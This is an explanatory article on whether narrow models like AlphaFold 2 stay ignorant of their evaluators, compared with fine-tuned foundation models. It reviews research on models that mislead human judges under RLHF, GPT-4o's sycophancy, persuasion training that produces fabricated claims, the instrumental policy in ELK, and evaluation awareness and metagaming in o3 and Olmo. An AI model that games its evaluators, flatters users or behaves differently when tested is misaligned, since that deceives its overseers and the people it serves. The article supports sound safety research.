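# Narrow Models Trained from Scratch versus Fine-Tuned Foundation Models: The Safety Trade-off

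## What is the difference between a narrow model trained from scratch and a fine-tuned foundation model?

An AI service is a computer system that performs one bounded task on request, such as translating a document, recognising speech or predicting the shape of a protein. Developers can build one by starting a neural network from random weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and training it only on data from that task or its domain, which gives a narrow model. They can instead take a foundation model, a large model already trained on broad data (usually including much of the internet's text), and adapt it to the task.

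The choice between the two affects cost and quality, and it may also affect safety. A model trained only on protein data has had little chance to learn who will check its work or how, while a foundation model trained on internet text has had ample chance. Without that knowledge, the narrow model may be less able to game the checks.

Protein structure prediction is a good test case because research groups have tried both kinds of model on it. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists call residues once they are in the chain. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, and finding that shape by experiment takes months or years. Biologists had determined the shapes of about 100,000 distinct proteins, out of billions of known sequences, when *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) described the system now known as AlphaFold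 2. The system takes a protein's sequence of residues and predicts the positions of its atoms.

### From scratch: AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 uses only data about proteins. DeepMind trained it on structures released by 30 April 2018 in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimental results. According to the article *Structural biology*, the archive held more than 170,000 structures in that period. For each protein, the network receives the sequence, an alignment of sequences from evolutionarily related proteins and, where they exist, the coordinates of a few similar proteins. The alignment helps because residues that touch in the folded protein tend to mutate together, so correlated changes suggest which residues are in contact.

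Training repeats a short loop. The network predicts a structure, a program compares it with the experimental one, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to shrink the error. The main error measure is the frame-aligned point error. It takes the viewpoint of one residue at a time and asks where every atom appears from there. If T is the position and orientation of residue i in the prediction, p is the predicted position of atom j, and asterisks mark the true values, then the error for that pair is

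d = ‖T⁻¹p − T\*⁻¹p\*‖

The loss averages d over all pairs and caps large values so that a few badly misplaced atoms do not dominate. Positions are compared relative to the protein itself, so rotating or shifting the whole structure does not change the loss. Smaller terms train the model to predict the distances between residues, recover blanked-out entries in the alignment, and estimate the accuracy of its own prediction.

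The first stage of training AlphaFold 2 took about a week on 128 cores of Google's AI chips. The team then trained it for about four more days on longer stretches of protein, 384 residues instead of 256, and called this "fine-tuning". In this comparison, fine-tuning means further training a pretrained model on a smaller dataset for a particular task. AlphaFold 2's second stage doesn't fit that definition, because the model had no broad pretraining to build on and the stage used more of the same kind of data. The team also had a trained network predict structures for about 350,000 extra sequences, kept the confident predictions, and trained again from scratch on a mixture of these and the experimental structures. The larger dataset still covered only protein structures.

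The trained AlphaFold 2 network maintains two internal tables, one for the aligned sequences and one for pairs of residues, and turns them into coordinates. It does not take in or produce natural language. It has learned patterns in evolution, geometry and, to some extent, the contents of the Protein Data Bank. Jumper and colleagues note that it tends to produce the structure most likely to appear in a Protein Data Bank entry, including the shape a protein takes around an ion that is absent from the input.

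An evaluator is any person, program or laboratory measurement that judges a model's output in training, testing or use. AlphaFold 2 had several. During training, a program computed its loss. In the summer of 2020, a round of a biennial blind contest, CASP14, tested its predictions against structures that laboratories had recently solved but not yet made public. After its release, biologists tried to fit its predictions to their own experimental data. The training data contained no information about the people, institutions and procedures behind these judgements. AlphaFold 2 is therefore an example of evaluator ignorance, which means that a model has no usable knowledge of who or what evaluates it, or how.

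The network does contain some information about how its output will be assessed, though. One small component predicts the score that the structure the network produces will get on lDDT, a measure of local accuracy that outside assessors also use. This estimate falls far short of a representation of the contest itself.

### From a foundation model: RumiFold

In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) set out to teach the same task to a chatbot. They began with Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba had already done the expensive part, general pretraining. This is the first and largest stage of training a foundation model, and it uses broad data that isn't specific to any one task. For a language model, it mostly means predicting the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing.

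Lu and colleagues kept all those weights frozen. They attached adapters to each of the model's 36 layers, adding about 700 million new weights whose output is added to that of the frozen ones. A separate network, already trained on protein sequences, turns each residue into a list of numbers, and a trained "bridge" converts that list into the form in which the chat model normally receives words. The protein passes through the chat model twice. A final layer with only about 45,000 weights then outputs nine numbers per residue, three for its position and six for its orientation.

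The task data resemble AlphaFold 2's, with about 1.6 million structures drawn from the Protein Data Bank and a database of AlphaFold's own predictions. The main loss is again the frame-aligned point error, with small penalties for wrong bond lengths and colliding atoms. The two models therefore optimise nearly the same folding objective, but differ in what their weights already encoded before training on it began.

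They also differ in their outputs. Once RumiFold could predict protein structures, its developers trained it to answer questions in English about the structures it had predicted, and then about what proteins do. To preserve its language ability, they mixed in 823,000 ordinary conversations and penalised departures from the original model's word predictions. This only partly worked. Compared with the original Qwen, accuracy fell by 14.2 percentage points on MMLU, a broad exam covering dozens of academic subjects, and by 21.1 points on a set of school mathematics problems.

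Those losses are large, but the model is still a generalist. Because the original weights are frozen, switching off the adapters fully restores the original Qwen3-8B. *Calpha* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead retrained every weight of a later model, Qwen3.5-9B. A quarter of the language data was general text and the rest was protein tasks. Accuracy on 350 questions from a harder version of MMLU fell from 77.4% to 70.3%. Together, the results show that a model can fold proteins and still keep most of a chatbot's knowledge. But both groups deliberately included general material in training, so the results don't show how much of that knowledge would survive training on proteins alone.

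RumiFold is evaluated much as AlphaFold 2 was, with a loss program, a benchmark of 334 single-chain proteins, and targets from a later round of CASP. But Qwen's pretraining text very probably included accounts of CASP, definitions of its scores, and a great deal about how people test AI systems. The folding data does not add to that knowledge, and the folding loss is not designed to remove it.

Fine-tuning can also use reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A grader is an automated evaluator that assigns these scores, or rewards, during training. For many questions about proteins, a program can check the model's answers against known coordinates. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, wrote such programs for twelve types of question, such as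 whether two residues are in contact. They used the computed answers as fixed targets for the model to imitate. The same programs would serve as a grader if a developer used them to score the model's own attempts and trained it on those scores.

### Drexler's AI services, and how developers build them now

The idea of advanced AI as a large collection of bounded services comes from *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler argued that developers deliver services such as translation, image recognition and internet search, and that a growing stock of these could come to cover any task people want done, including developing new services. Much earlier writing had assumed that a very capable AI would be a single agent pursuing its own goals. Each service in Drexler's account has limits on its purpose, scope of action,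 resources and permissible side effects. For example, the software in a self-driving car drives particular cars, usually on particular streets, and a system for studying cancer would run experiments in particular laboratories.

Drexler never required narrow knowledge, although some readers thought he was describing a world in which developers train a separate narrow model for every task. The date of his report encourages that reading, because it appeared in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's first paper on its language model GPT-2 and before fine-tuning a foundation model became the usual way to build a service. Drexler accepted that tight bounds on knowledge could restrict what a system can do, but argued that a bounded task does not need them. His example was translation, which requires knowledge of sport, technical subjects and human motives, although the service only turns one string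 of text into another.

Practice has since moved towards general models. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observe in *On the creation of narrow AI* that developers who want a model for one domain typically fine-tune a general one, with some notable exceptions. Many teams do not fine-tune at all. In a 2025–2026 survey of AI engineers by DataTalks.Club, an online data community, 76% used simple prompts and 71% used retrieval, which means fetching relevant documents and adding them to the model's input. Only 29% used fine-tuning. In *State of AI*, an undated survey by the web-hosting company Vercel, 86% of respondents said they do not train their own models, and 12% said they customise a model by fine-tuning it. Both surveys seem to have reached mainly people who build on language models, so they probably undercount teams that train other kinds of models, such as networks for medical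 images. With that caveat, the typical AI service in 2026 appears to run on a general model whose weights the service's developer has not changed.

The exceptions tend to be tasks with plentiful data that isn't text. The best known is predicting protein structure, where the leading specialist systems remain more accurate than either of the chatbot builds described above. Driving is another candidate. Michaud and colleagues point out that self-driving cars do not need training on a broad corpus of text, though individual carmakers may still use it. Games are also an exception. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, learned chess and Go by playing against itself.

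Evaluator ignorance depends on the content of the training data, not on the number of training stages, as a borderline case shows. *Boosting In-Silicon Directed Evolution with Fine-Tuned Protein Language Model and Tree Search* (2025) applies fine-tuning, now standard for adapting text models to mathematics, coding or medicine, to a protein language model. Such a model learns from amino-acid sequences as a chatbot learns from sentences. The fine-tuning trains it to fill in hidden residues in sequences from one protein family. Like RumiFold, the model has a pretraining stage and a fine-tuning stage, but neither need contain any human language.

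### Three kinds of narrowness

Calling an AI system narrow can mean that it learned from narrow data, that its training had a narrow objective, or that its operator gives it narrow permissions. A system can easily be narrow in one of these ways but not the others.

AlphaFold 2's training data is narrow, but a model can have a narrow objective without narrow data. Lu and colleagues built a second model, RumiFold-Struct, which they trained only to fold proteins, for 176,000 updates. Its objective is about as narrow as AlphaFold 2's, but it is built on Qwen's frozen weights, which still hold what Qwen learned from Alibaba's training text. A loss that measures the positions of atoms does not penalise a model for also holding facts about CASP.

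The operator sets a system's permissions at deployment. They cover which inputs the system accepts, which tools and accounts it can reach, and how long it may run. An operator could put an ordinary chat model with a folding component behind a web form that accepts only amino-acid sequences and returns only coordinates. From the outside, the system would look just like AlphaFold 2, but it would chat again if the operator removed the form. Conversely, a laboratory could connect AlphaFold 2 to machines that synthesise proteins without a human check, which would give a model with narrow data rather wide permissions.

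Only narrow training data keeps a model ignorant of its evaluators. That ignorance depends on what the weights contain, and neither a narrow objective nor narrow permissions reliably remove anything from them. A service can therefore meet all of Drexler's bounds and still hold detailed knowledge of the people and programs that judge it. The narrow data must also exclude information about evaluators. A network trained from scratch only on marked school essays would count as a narrow model, but it would learn a good deal about what teachers reward.

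A narrow model trained from scratch on suitable data has little chance to learn who evaluates it or how, but its developer gives up the skill and savings that general pretraining brings. Fine-tuning a foundation model keeps both, along with much of whatever the model has already learned about its evaluators.

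## Why might a model be safer if it does not know its evaluators?

When a system has learned what its evaluators find convincing, their approval is weaker evidence that its work is good. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) use this point to argue for AI systems that do not model people.

Kumar and Garrabrant used "human model" to mean any representation inside an AI system of how people think, judge or behave. One of their examples is a network that predicts whether people will approve of a described outcome. That approval only approximates what people would want after full reflection. Kumar and Garrabrant were writing about artificial general intelligence, a system capable across most domains, so not all of their argument applies to a bounded service.

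### The lost audit

Their main example is an AI system that designs a mass transit network for a new city. The developers are not certain that it is safe, so they first run it in isolation on data from an invented city, and then from stranger ones. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and supporting arguments. The developers must then decide whether to use the system on the real city.

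Kumar and Garrabrant argue that a system with no model of people is less likely to mislead its evaluators. Suppose planners are judging a system's transport design. If the system knows little beyond facts about transport, a design that looks good to the planners probably is good. A system that has learned what planners approve of could also produce a bad design that appeals to them. The planners can't tell the two cases apart, because the test is their own judgement. If appealing bad designs are easier to find than good ones, the developers should expect to be fooled.

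The developers have lost an independent audit. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that a human model raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the process that audits them. Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. They compare the problem to an exam, where a pupil's score is a fair measure of knowledge if the pupil studied the subject, but mostly measures skill at passing exams if the pupil studied only past papers.

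Bayes' rule shows how much an audit can lose. Write G for "the design is good" and B for "the design is bad". Then

P(G | pass) = P(pass | G) P(G) / [P(pass | G) P(G) + P(pass | B) P(B)]

Suppose 60 of every 100 designs a system produces are good, and auditors pass 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones. They then pass 54 good designs and 4 bad ones, so a design that passes has a 93% chance (54/58) of being good. If the system models its auditors and gets 70% of its bad designs past them, they pass 28 bad designs along with the 54 good ones, and the chance falls to 66% (54/82). If bad designs passed as often as good ones, the chance would be 60%, the same as without an audit.

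These numbers are illustrative and assume that both systems produce equally good work. Knowledge of people might well improve a transit design. But with the weaker audit, about 91% of the system's designs would have to be good before the audit to bring the figure back to 93%.

### Pressure inside and outside training

Kumar and Garrabrant accept that a system's ignorance of people does not fully protect the audit. When developers reject a flawed design, they debug the system and try again, and over many rounds this favours systems whose flaws the developers cannot see. In the example, auditors reject 36 of the ignorant system's bad designs. Suppose debugging fixes 24 of these but only hides the flaw in the other 12, so that every design then passes. The developers now have more good designs, but only 84% of the designs that pass are good.

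Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation and consider it the lesser worry. In-loop optimisation, where the system itself searches for outputs that its human model predicts people will approve of, happens far more often. Training often takes many thousands of updates, and no team audits and debugs a system that many times.

The in-loop problem arises only when a model has both knowledge of its judges and pressure to please them. RumiFold-Struct, the folding-only model built on a chatbot, probably has plenty of knowledge about its judges but is under little pressure to please them. Most of the experimental evidence concerns the pressure.

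OpenAI lost an independent check on a model in this way in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, with a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before launch, it tried the model on a small number of users and looked at measures that included the same ratings. The users seemed to like the model, and the automated evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The company began withdrawing the update within days because the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The experts' impressions were a better check on the new reward than the user trial, which measured much the same thing as the reward itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had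 combined to cause the problem, so the ratings may be only part of the cause.

Pressure from a judge can also change behaviour quickly. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded two small language models only for shifting a listener's belief. When the listener was stubborn, fabricated claims in games based on Old Bailey cases rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. Models trained against a stubborn listener used false information at a rate of nearly 1, compared with 0.73 for those trained against a neutral one.

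The best-known attempt to measure the effect on human judges is less secure than it first appeared. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on an automated imitation of people's ratings. People had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. After RLHF, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Models trained on whether their answers were actually correct misled people far less.

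The human audit was therefore weak even before this training. If bad designs in the transit example passed 46.7% of the time before training and 70.2% after, the chance that a passing design is good would fall from 74% to 66%, a much smaller drop than the one from 93%.

Even these figures may overstate the effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the grader for the reading task never received the passage. The model received so little of the passage that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from it. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and persuasion was the main way to earn reward. Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three set-ups, using a newer base model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% with no sign of metric gaming.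 When they put the missing-text problems back, accuracy fell to around chance but the gaming did not return, so the change of model may also have mattered. They did not repeat the tests on people.

Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that it has happened in real products. It is uncertain how strong the effect is in ordinary training. Their repaired experiment suggests that it depends heavily on whether the model can find the right answer and the grader can recognise it. These experiments support the part of Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about pressure, but they don't test the part about ignorance because every model in them had general pretraining.

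### The risk from bugs

In their other main argument, Kumar and Garrabrant assume that developers will make mistakes. Even a team with a sound theory of safe AI may write faulty code and build a system slightly different from the one it intended. The team should therefore want every system close to the intended design to be safe too. A faulty system is more likely to be merely useless if it knows little about what people value, whereas one that knows a great deal can use that knowledge to harm them.

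They describe three ways this could happen. A sign error could make the system pursue the opposite of what people want. A fault could lead the system to hide its activity or manipulate its operators, which is much easier with a good model of human psychology. And if a poorly secured system cares about human values, outsiders could threaten those values to control it.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a sign error of this kind. OpenAI researchers were training a language model on human ratings when a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. The reversed reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed a penalty term, so the model kept writing natural language. The raters had instructions to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote only that, even when the prompt was innocent. The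 researchers were asleep and found the problem only after training had finished.

The same sign error in AlphaFold 2 would reward wrong atomic positions and probably produce a useless tangle of atoms. The language model's failure was worse than useless because the model had data about human preferences. But a model can contain dangerous information without modelling anyone's mind. A drug-design system that predicts toxicity contains information about what harms people, so a sign error could lead it to propose poisons. Such bugs are therefore a reason to prefer narrow models only when their data also leaves out information about what could hurt people.

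### The "behaviorist genie"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had proposed a similar restriction earlier. *Behaviorist genie*, an article on the explainer website Arbital, defines a behaviorist genie as an AI "averted from modeling minds in more detail than some whitelisted class of models". In this literature, a genie is an advanced AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user. "Behaviorist" refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who avoided describing the inner workings of the mind.

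Yudkowsky's article lists four dangers that might be reduced by restricting an AI to understanding only material objects and technology. The AI might otherwise deceive or manipulate its programmers, or model people in such detail that the models themselves could suffer, which the article calls mindcrime. It might also improve its own design, or be influenced by reasoning about hostile superintelligences far away. A restricted AI could still accomplish very important things, but the drawback would be severe, because it could not help its developers work out what people value, or help much with research on minds, including its own.

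The article sketches two ways to build an AI that limits its modelling of minds. An AI that can modify itself might detect when a problem is about to require modelling a mind, and switch to a small set of approved models. Alternatively, developers could use algorithms they understand to build an AI that does not improve itself, and shape its abilities so that it is poor at modelling people. Both approaches need a reliable way to tell when the AI is modelling a human or something that humans have affected. Having people approve each new topic might work, but not if the AI raises a new one every second.

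A narrow model trained from scratch achieves part of the same goal more easily, because its developers leave people out of the data and do not need to control what a general AI thinks about. But the model can do much less than the AI Yudkowsky wanted, which could master technology in general.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted in a comment on the article that anyone would accept such a large loss of ability for the sake of safety. The researcher Rohin Shah later made this objection about competitiveness in more detail. Christiano also doubted that the restriction would make the problem much easier. He argued that if an AI is safe only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in another way. This is a strong reason not to rely on ignorance as the main safeguard for a powerful general system, but a weaker objection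 to using it as a second safeguard, which is closer to what Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind.

### Honest answers and predicted approval

Christiano (2021) later gave a more precise account of how knowledge of people could do harm. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, he imagines training an AI to do a job, such as making money, and also to answer questions about the world, such as "why did Alice just wire $1000 into my bank account?" The developers train it on questions people can answer reliably, and hope it will also answer truthfully when people do not know the answer.

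Two different policies would do well in this training. The AI could follow what Christiano calls the intended policy and answer honestly from what it knows, or it could follow the instrumental policy and give whatever answer scores well, for example by predicting what a person would say. The two policies give the same answers whenever people know the truth, but different answers when people are mistaken.

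A puzzle from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) illustrates the difference. A camera watches a diamond on a pedestal. In one case the diamond is still there. In the other it is gone, but the camera shows the same picture. ARC's *ELK prize results* explains that, when asked whether the diamond is still there, an AI that predicts a human's answer will reply "yes" both times, while an AI that reports what it knows will reply "no" in the second case.

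Christiano gives two reasons why training might produce the predictor. If people make predictable mistakes in the training answers, copying those mistakes scores better than answering honestly. And if the AI already models people for its main job, it can reuse that model to predict their answers, whereas to answer honestly it must also learn to translate what it knows into human language.

Some of Christiano's own illustrative figures show why hiding information about people might help. Suppose that honest translation takes 10,000 bits to specify, while predicting people takes only 1,000 bits once the AI contains a model of them. A learning process that favours simple solutions will tend to choose prediction. If the AI has no human model, it must first build one, at a cost of H bits. The comparison is then

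- honest answering: 10,000 bits
- predicting people: 1,000 + H bits

Honesty is simpler whenever H is more than 9,000. On this account, a model's not knowing its evaluators makes the bad policy harder to learn without making the honest policy any easier.

### Why Christiano rejected the idea

Christiano considered this remedy in June 2021 and agreed that it would defeat the argument about reusing a human model. He still preferred other approaches because of three problems.

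One is leakage. An AI that observes the human world will see things people made, and these reveal something about how people reason and which concepts they find natural. Each clue reduces H. The AI might then learn a mixture of the two policies, using what it has learned about people wherever that improves its score. Christiano thought a moderate amount of leakage might be harmless but was uncomfortable relying on that.

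The training answers also reveal how people see the world. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, another of Christiano's posts, describes an idealised person who looks at some observations, infers what probably happened and answers accordingly. From enough examples, an AI could learn to work out what this person would observe and conclude, and ignore anything it knew that the person could not see. Shah's summary of the problem gives the example of a robot hand that only appeared to be grasping an object. Hiding other facts about people does not stop the AI from learning to answer this way.

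Later theory supports this objection. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, studied idealised agents that act optimally however their environment changes. They proved that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the pattern of mistakes can be learned, every such agent will give the answers the evaluator believes instead of honest ones. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that has no preference among equally capable agents may still produce one that simulates the evaluator. The theorems show that training cannot guarantee honest answers under these conditions, but real models fall short of the ideal, so the theorems do not predict how often training will fail. Nor do they assume that the agent knows anything about its evaluator in advance.

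Christiano's third objection is to "security through obscurity". In cryptography, a good system stays secure even when an attacker knows how it works, as long as a key is secret. Hiding information about people means keeping a fixed set of facts from a learner that grows steadily more capable, and the protection fails if the learner works them out. Christiano wanted methods that would still work when an AI had a good model of people and of its own training.

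One such method tells the model about its evaluator. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, trained a language model to check simple additions, using a reward that favoured agreeing with the user. Each training example carried a label describing how easily the evaluator could be swayed. At test time, the label described an evaluator that could not be swayed. The model wrongly agreed with users 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. Three of the nine training runs failed to produce the effect, and the task was tiny. Still, the method depends on the model understanding a description of its evaluator, so a developer who kept the model from knowing its evaluators could not use it. Drexler also leaned towards giving models this knowledge in 2019, when he wanted AI services "informed by strong models of human (dis)approval".

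### Which objections apply to a protein or chess model?

All three apply to a system that answers people's questions. Such a system cannot really be kept ignorant of its evaluators, because its training data consists of human language and judgements, and it cannot learn the task without learning about the people who set it.

These arguments barely apply to a chess model trained by playing itself. Humans invented the rules of chess, but the model can learn almost nothing from them about how people judge an AI. The rules also determine the winner, so there is no mistaken evaluator for the model to imitate. And because the model's output is a move, nothing needs to be translated into human concepts.

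A protein model lies in between, but much closer to the chess model. Evolution produced most of the sequences in its data, so they reveal little about people. But the model does learn from its feedback. AlphaFold 2, for example, favours structures typical of the Protein Data Bank. Friedl and colleagues note that an evaluator need not be human, and by the same logic a protein model could learn the systematic errors of laboratory methods without knowing what a laboratory is. The worry about obscurity is small as long as the model's weights stay fixed and it sees only proteins. It would grow if developers connected the model to the internet or began training it on experts' ratings.

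Kumar and Garrabrant admit that a transit system for human passengers is difficult even to specify without modelling people, and that abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever designed them. They present their arguments as reasons for caution rather than as decisive.

Their audit argument also matters least where it is easiest to keep a model ignorant of people. A measured protein structure or a lost chess game is a sound check on a model whether or not it knows about people. Ignorance helps most when the training data contains little about people but people must judge the output by eye, such as when engineers review a proposed chip layout or chemists choose which of a thousand suggested molecules to make.

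## What do foundation models know about their evaluators, and does fine-tuning remove it?

Most AI services now run on foundation models, so the argument that these services are ignorant of their evaluators depends partly on how much foundation models know about evaluators, and on whether fine-tuning them for a single task would remove that knowledge.

Foundation models know some quite specific things about their evaluators. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI examined the written reasoning of checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model o3. Across five alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, this reasoning contained the word "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". Redwood Research is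 an AI safety organisation, and its name usually came up in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment. Elsewhere the model wrote about hidden tests, scoring by keywords, and the possibility that another language model would judge whether its answer was believable.

A model's knowledge of its evaluators leads to metric gaming only if the model is also disposed to use it and has an opportunity to do so. The model has an opportunity when its input reveals something about the evaluation and its output can affect the result. A student who knows what an examiner likes to read may not want to flatter the examiner, or may be taking a multiple-choice exam, where writing style can't affect the mark. Most experiments measure only one of knowledge, disposition and opportunity.

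### Telling a test from ordinary use

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it rather than using it. The simplest way to measure it is to ask the model. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary conversations and coding sessions. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions about whether it came from a test or from ordinary use.

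Li and colleagues scored the answers by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Each company's newest model outscored its older ones, so models released since then may well do better.

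This experiment measured only knowledge. Each model was asked to look for signs of a test, and a model that can find them on request might never consider them otherwise. Writing style also affected the scores. Among the ordinary transcripts, every model rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like, and which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in ratings.

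Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked inside the models instead. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Heidari and colleagues took 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. For each layer they calculated the average difference:

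v = (1/16) Σ [a(real user) − a(evaluator)]

where a is the layer's activations at the end of the prompt. The result is a direction in the space of possible activations, and it serves as a probe. To score a new prompt, the researchers measured how far its activations lie along v. A high score means that the model's internal state resembles its state when talking to a user, and a low score means that it resembles the state for an evaluator.

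They tested the probe on prompts not used to build it, half from an honesty benchmark called MASK and half from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. In all six open models they studied, which had 7 to 49 billion weights, AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer. A control with random directions indicated that the separation was specific to this probe. But 0.7 is a modest score, and the best layer was chosen from several dozen. At some layers of the Olmo models, the probe did worse than chance.

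Heidari and colleagues also checked whether the models mentioned the test. They had another language model read 3,000 responses from each of the six models and rate them from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (changing strategy because of the test). At least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0. The probe's rating of how test-like a prompt was correlated only weakly with whether the model mentioned a test, always below 0.19. Pushing a model's activations towards the "evaluator" end made it talk about tests more, by up to 1.5 points on the scale in one model. The information can therefore influence what a model writes, but models usually don't mention it.

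### Do the probes only detect exam papers?

Benchmark questions tend to look like exam questions, so a probe might pick up only their layout. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A standard probe, trained to tell benchmark questions from chat messages, was almost perfect on the benchmark questions. Devbunova then had another model rewrite ordinary chat messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, and the probe classed 94.5% of them as tests. It also missed every test prompt written as casual conversation.

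When Devbunova trained a new probe on all four combinations of purpose and layout, the error on the rewritten chat messages fell to 7.2%, and the probe recognised all the conversational test prompts. The activations therefore contain information besides layout, but it may not be the purpose of the prompt. The prompts used to check the new probe came from the same four sources as its training prompts, so the probe could have learned to recognise the sources.

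Heidari and colleagues' probe is less open to this objection. Its 16 pairs match in style, length and topic, and differ only in the words that indicate a test or a real user. But the prompts they scored with the probe did differ in style, length and topic, so those differences may still explain some of the separation.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, ran Devbunova's prompts on a much larger set of open models. On ordinary transcripts, the best of 37 models reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. When layout no longer revealed the answer, the best model scored 0.622 and several fell to about chance. Gemma 2 9B, for example, went from 0.676 to 0.508. Much of these small models' apparent ability to recognize tests therefore comes from recognizing what tests look like. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context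 with Model Scale* (2026) reports that larger models depend more on context.

But the same paper also reworded questions about whether a model was under its developers' oversight. The rewording pushed some models' answers below chance, while probes trained on the models' activations for the original wording still separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of at least 0.98.

The format objection matters a lot for anyone who wants to use a probe as an alarm, but less for the comparison with narrow models. A chatbot that recognises a benchmark by its layout has learned something about how people test AI, and AlphaFold 2 has not. Knowledge of what the grader rewards is more dangerous, and a model can't get it from layout.

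### When the knowledge appears in training

The Allen Institute for AI publishes checkpoints from every stage of its Olmo models' training, so researchers can look for evaluation awareness before and after fine-tuning. Heidari and colleagues found that the base models, which had only general pretraining, already separated test prompts from ordinary ones. The separation improved markedly after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and then stayed about the same.

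The direction of the probe also changed very little after that point. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are unrelated, was at least 0.998 between any two of the later stages. The similarity between these stages and the base model was about 0.72 for the smaller Olmo and 0.83 for the larger. Fine-tuning seems to have adjusted a distinction that the models had already learned in general pretraining.

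How often models talk about tests shows a different pattern. The table gives the share of responses in which the judge found at least a weak sign of awareness.

| Stage of training | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| General pretraining only | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After training on preferred answers | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| After training to reason | 3.2% | 6.1% |

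*Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) identifies a likely cause of the jump at supervised fine-tuning. Bharadwaj and Kirk tested the model on 444 prompts from safety tests, mostly harmful requests. At the end of general pretraining, about 1.2% of the model's chains of reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. The example answers for supervised fine-tuning came from another model, DeepSeek-R1, and 21% of its answers to a sample of safety prompts mentioned a possible test. Olmo probably learned to do the same by imitation. In the data for the next stage, only 8% of the preferred answers mentioned a possible test, and Olmo began to mention it less often. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate again by about half on average. Bharadwaj and Kirk could not explain this increase because the developer has not released the model's attempts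 from that stage.

The two teams disagree about the middle stage, where Heidari and colleagues saw no drop in the larger model. The teams used different prompts, and rates vary a lot between prompt sets. Both found that the base model very rarely mentioned tests, even though the probe shows it could already tell the difference. This ability came from general pretraining, and the habit of mentioning tests came mostly from later stages.

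Reinforcement learning can make a model mention alignment tests more often. Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied o3 checkpoints from a phase of reinforcement learning that trained the model to be more capable, before any safety training. None of the training tasks in that phase were alignment tests, but the share of responses to alignment tests that mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. They also tracked metagaming, their term for any reasoning about scoring or oversight that goes beyond what the task describes, and found that it rose on tests of ordinary engineering ability too.

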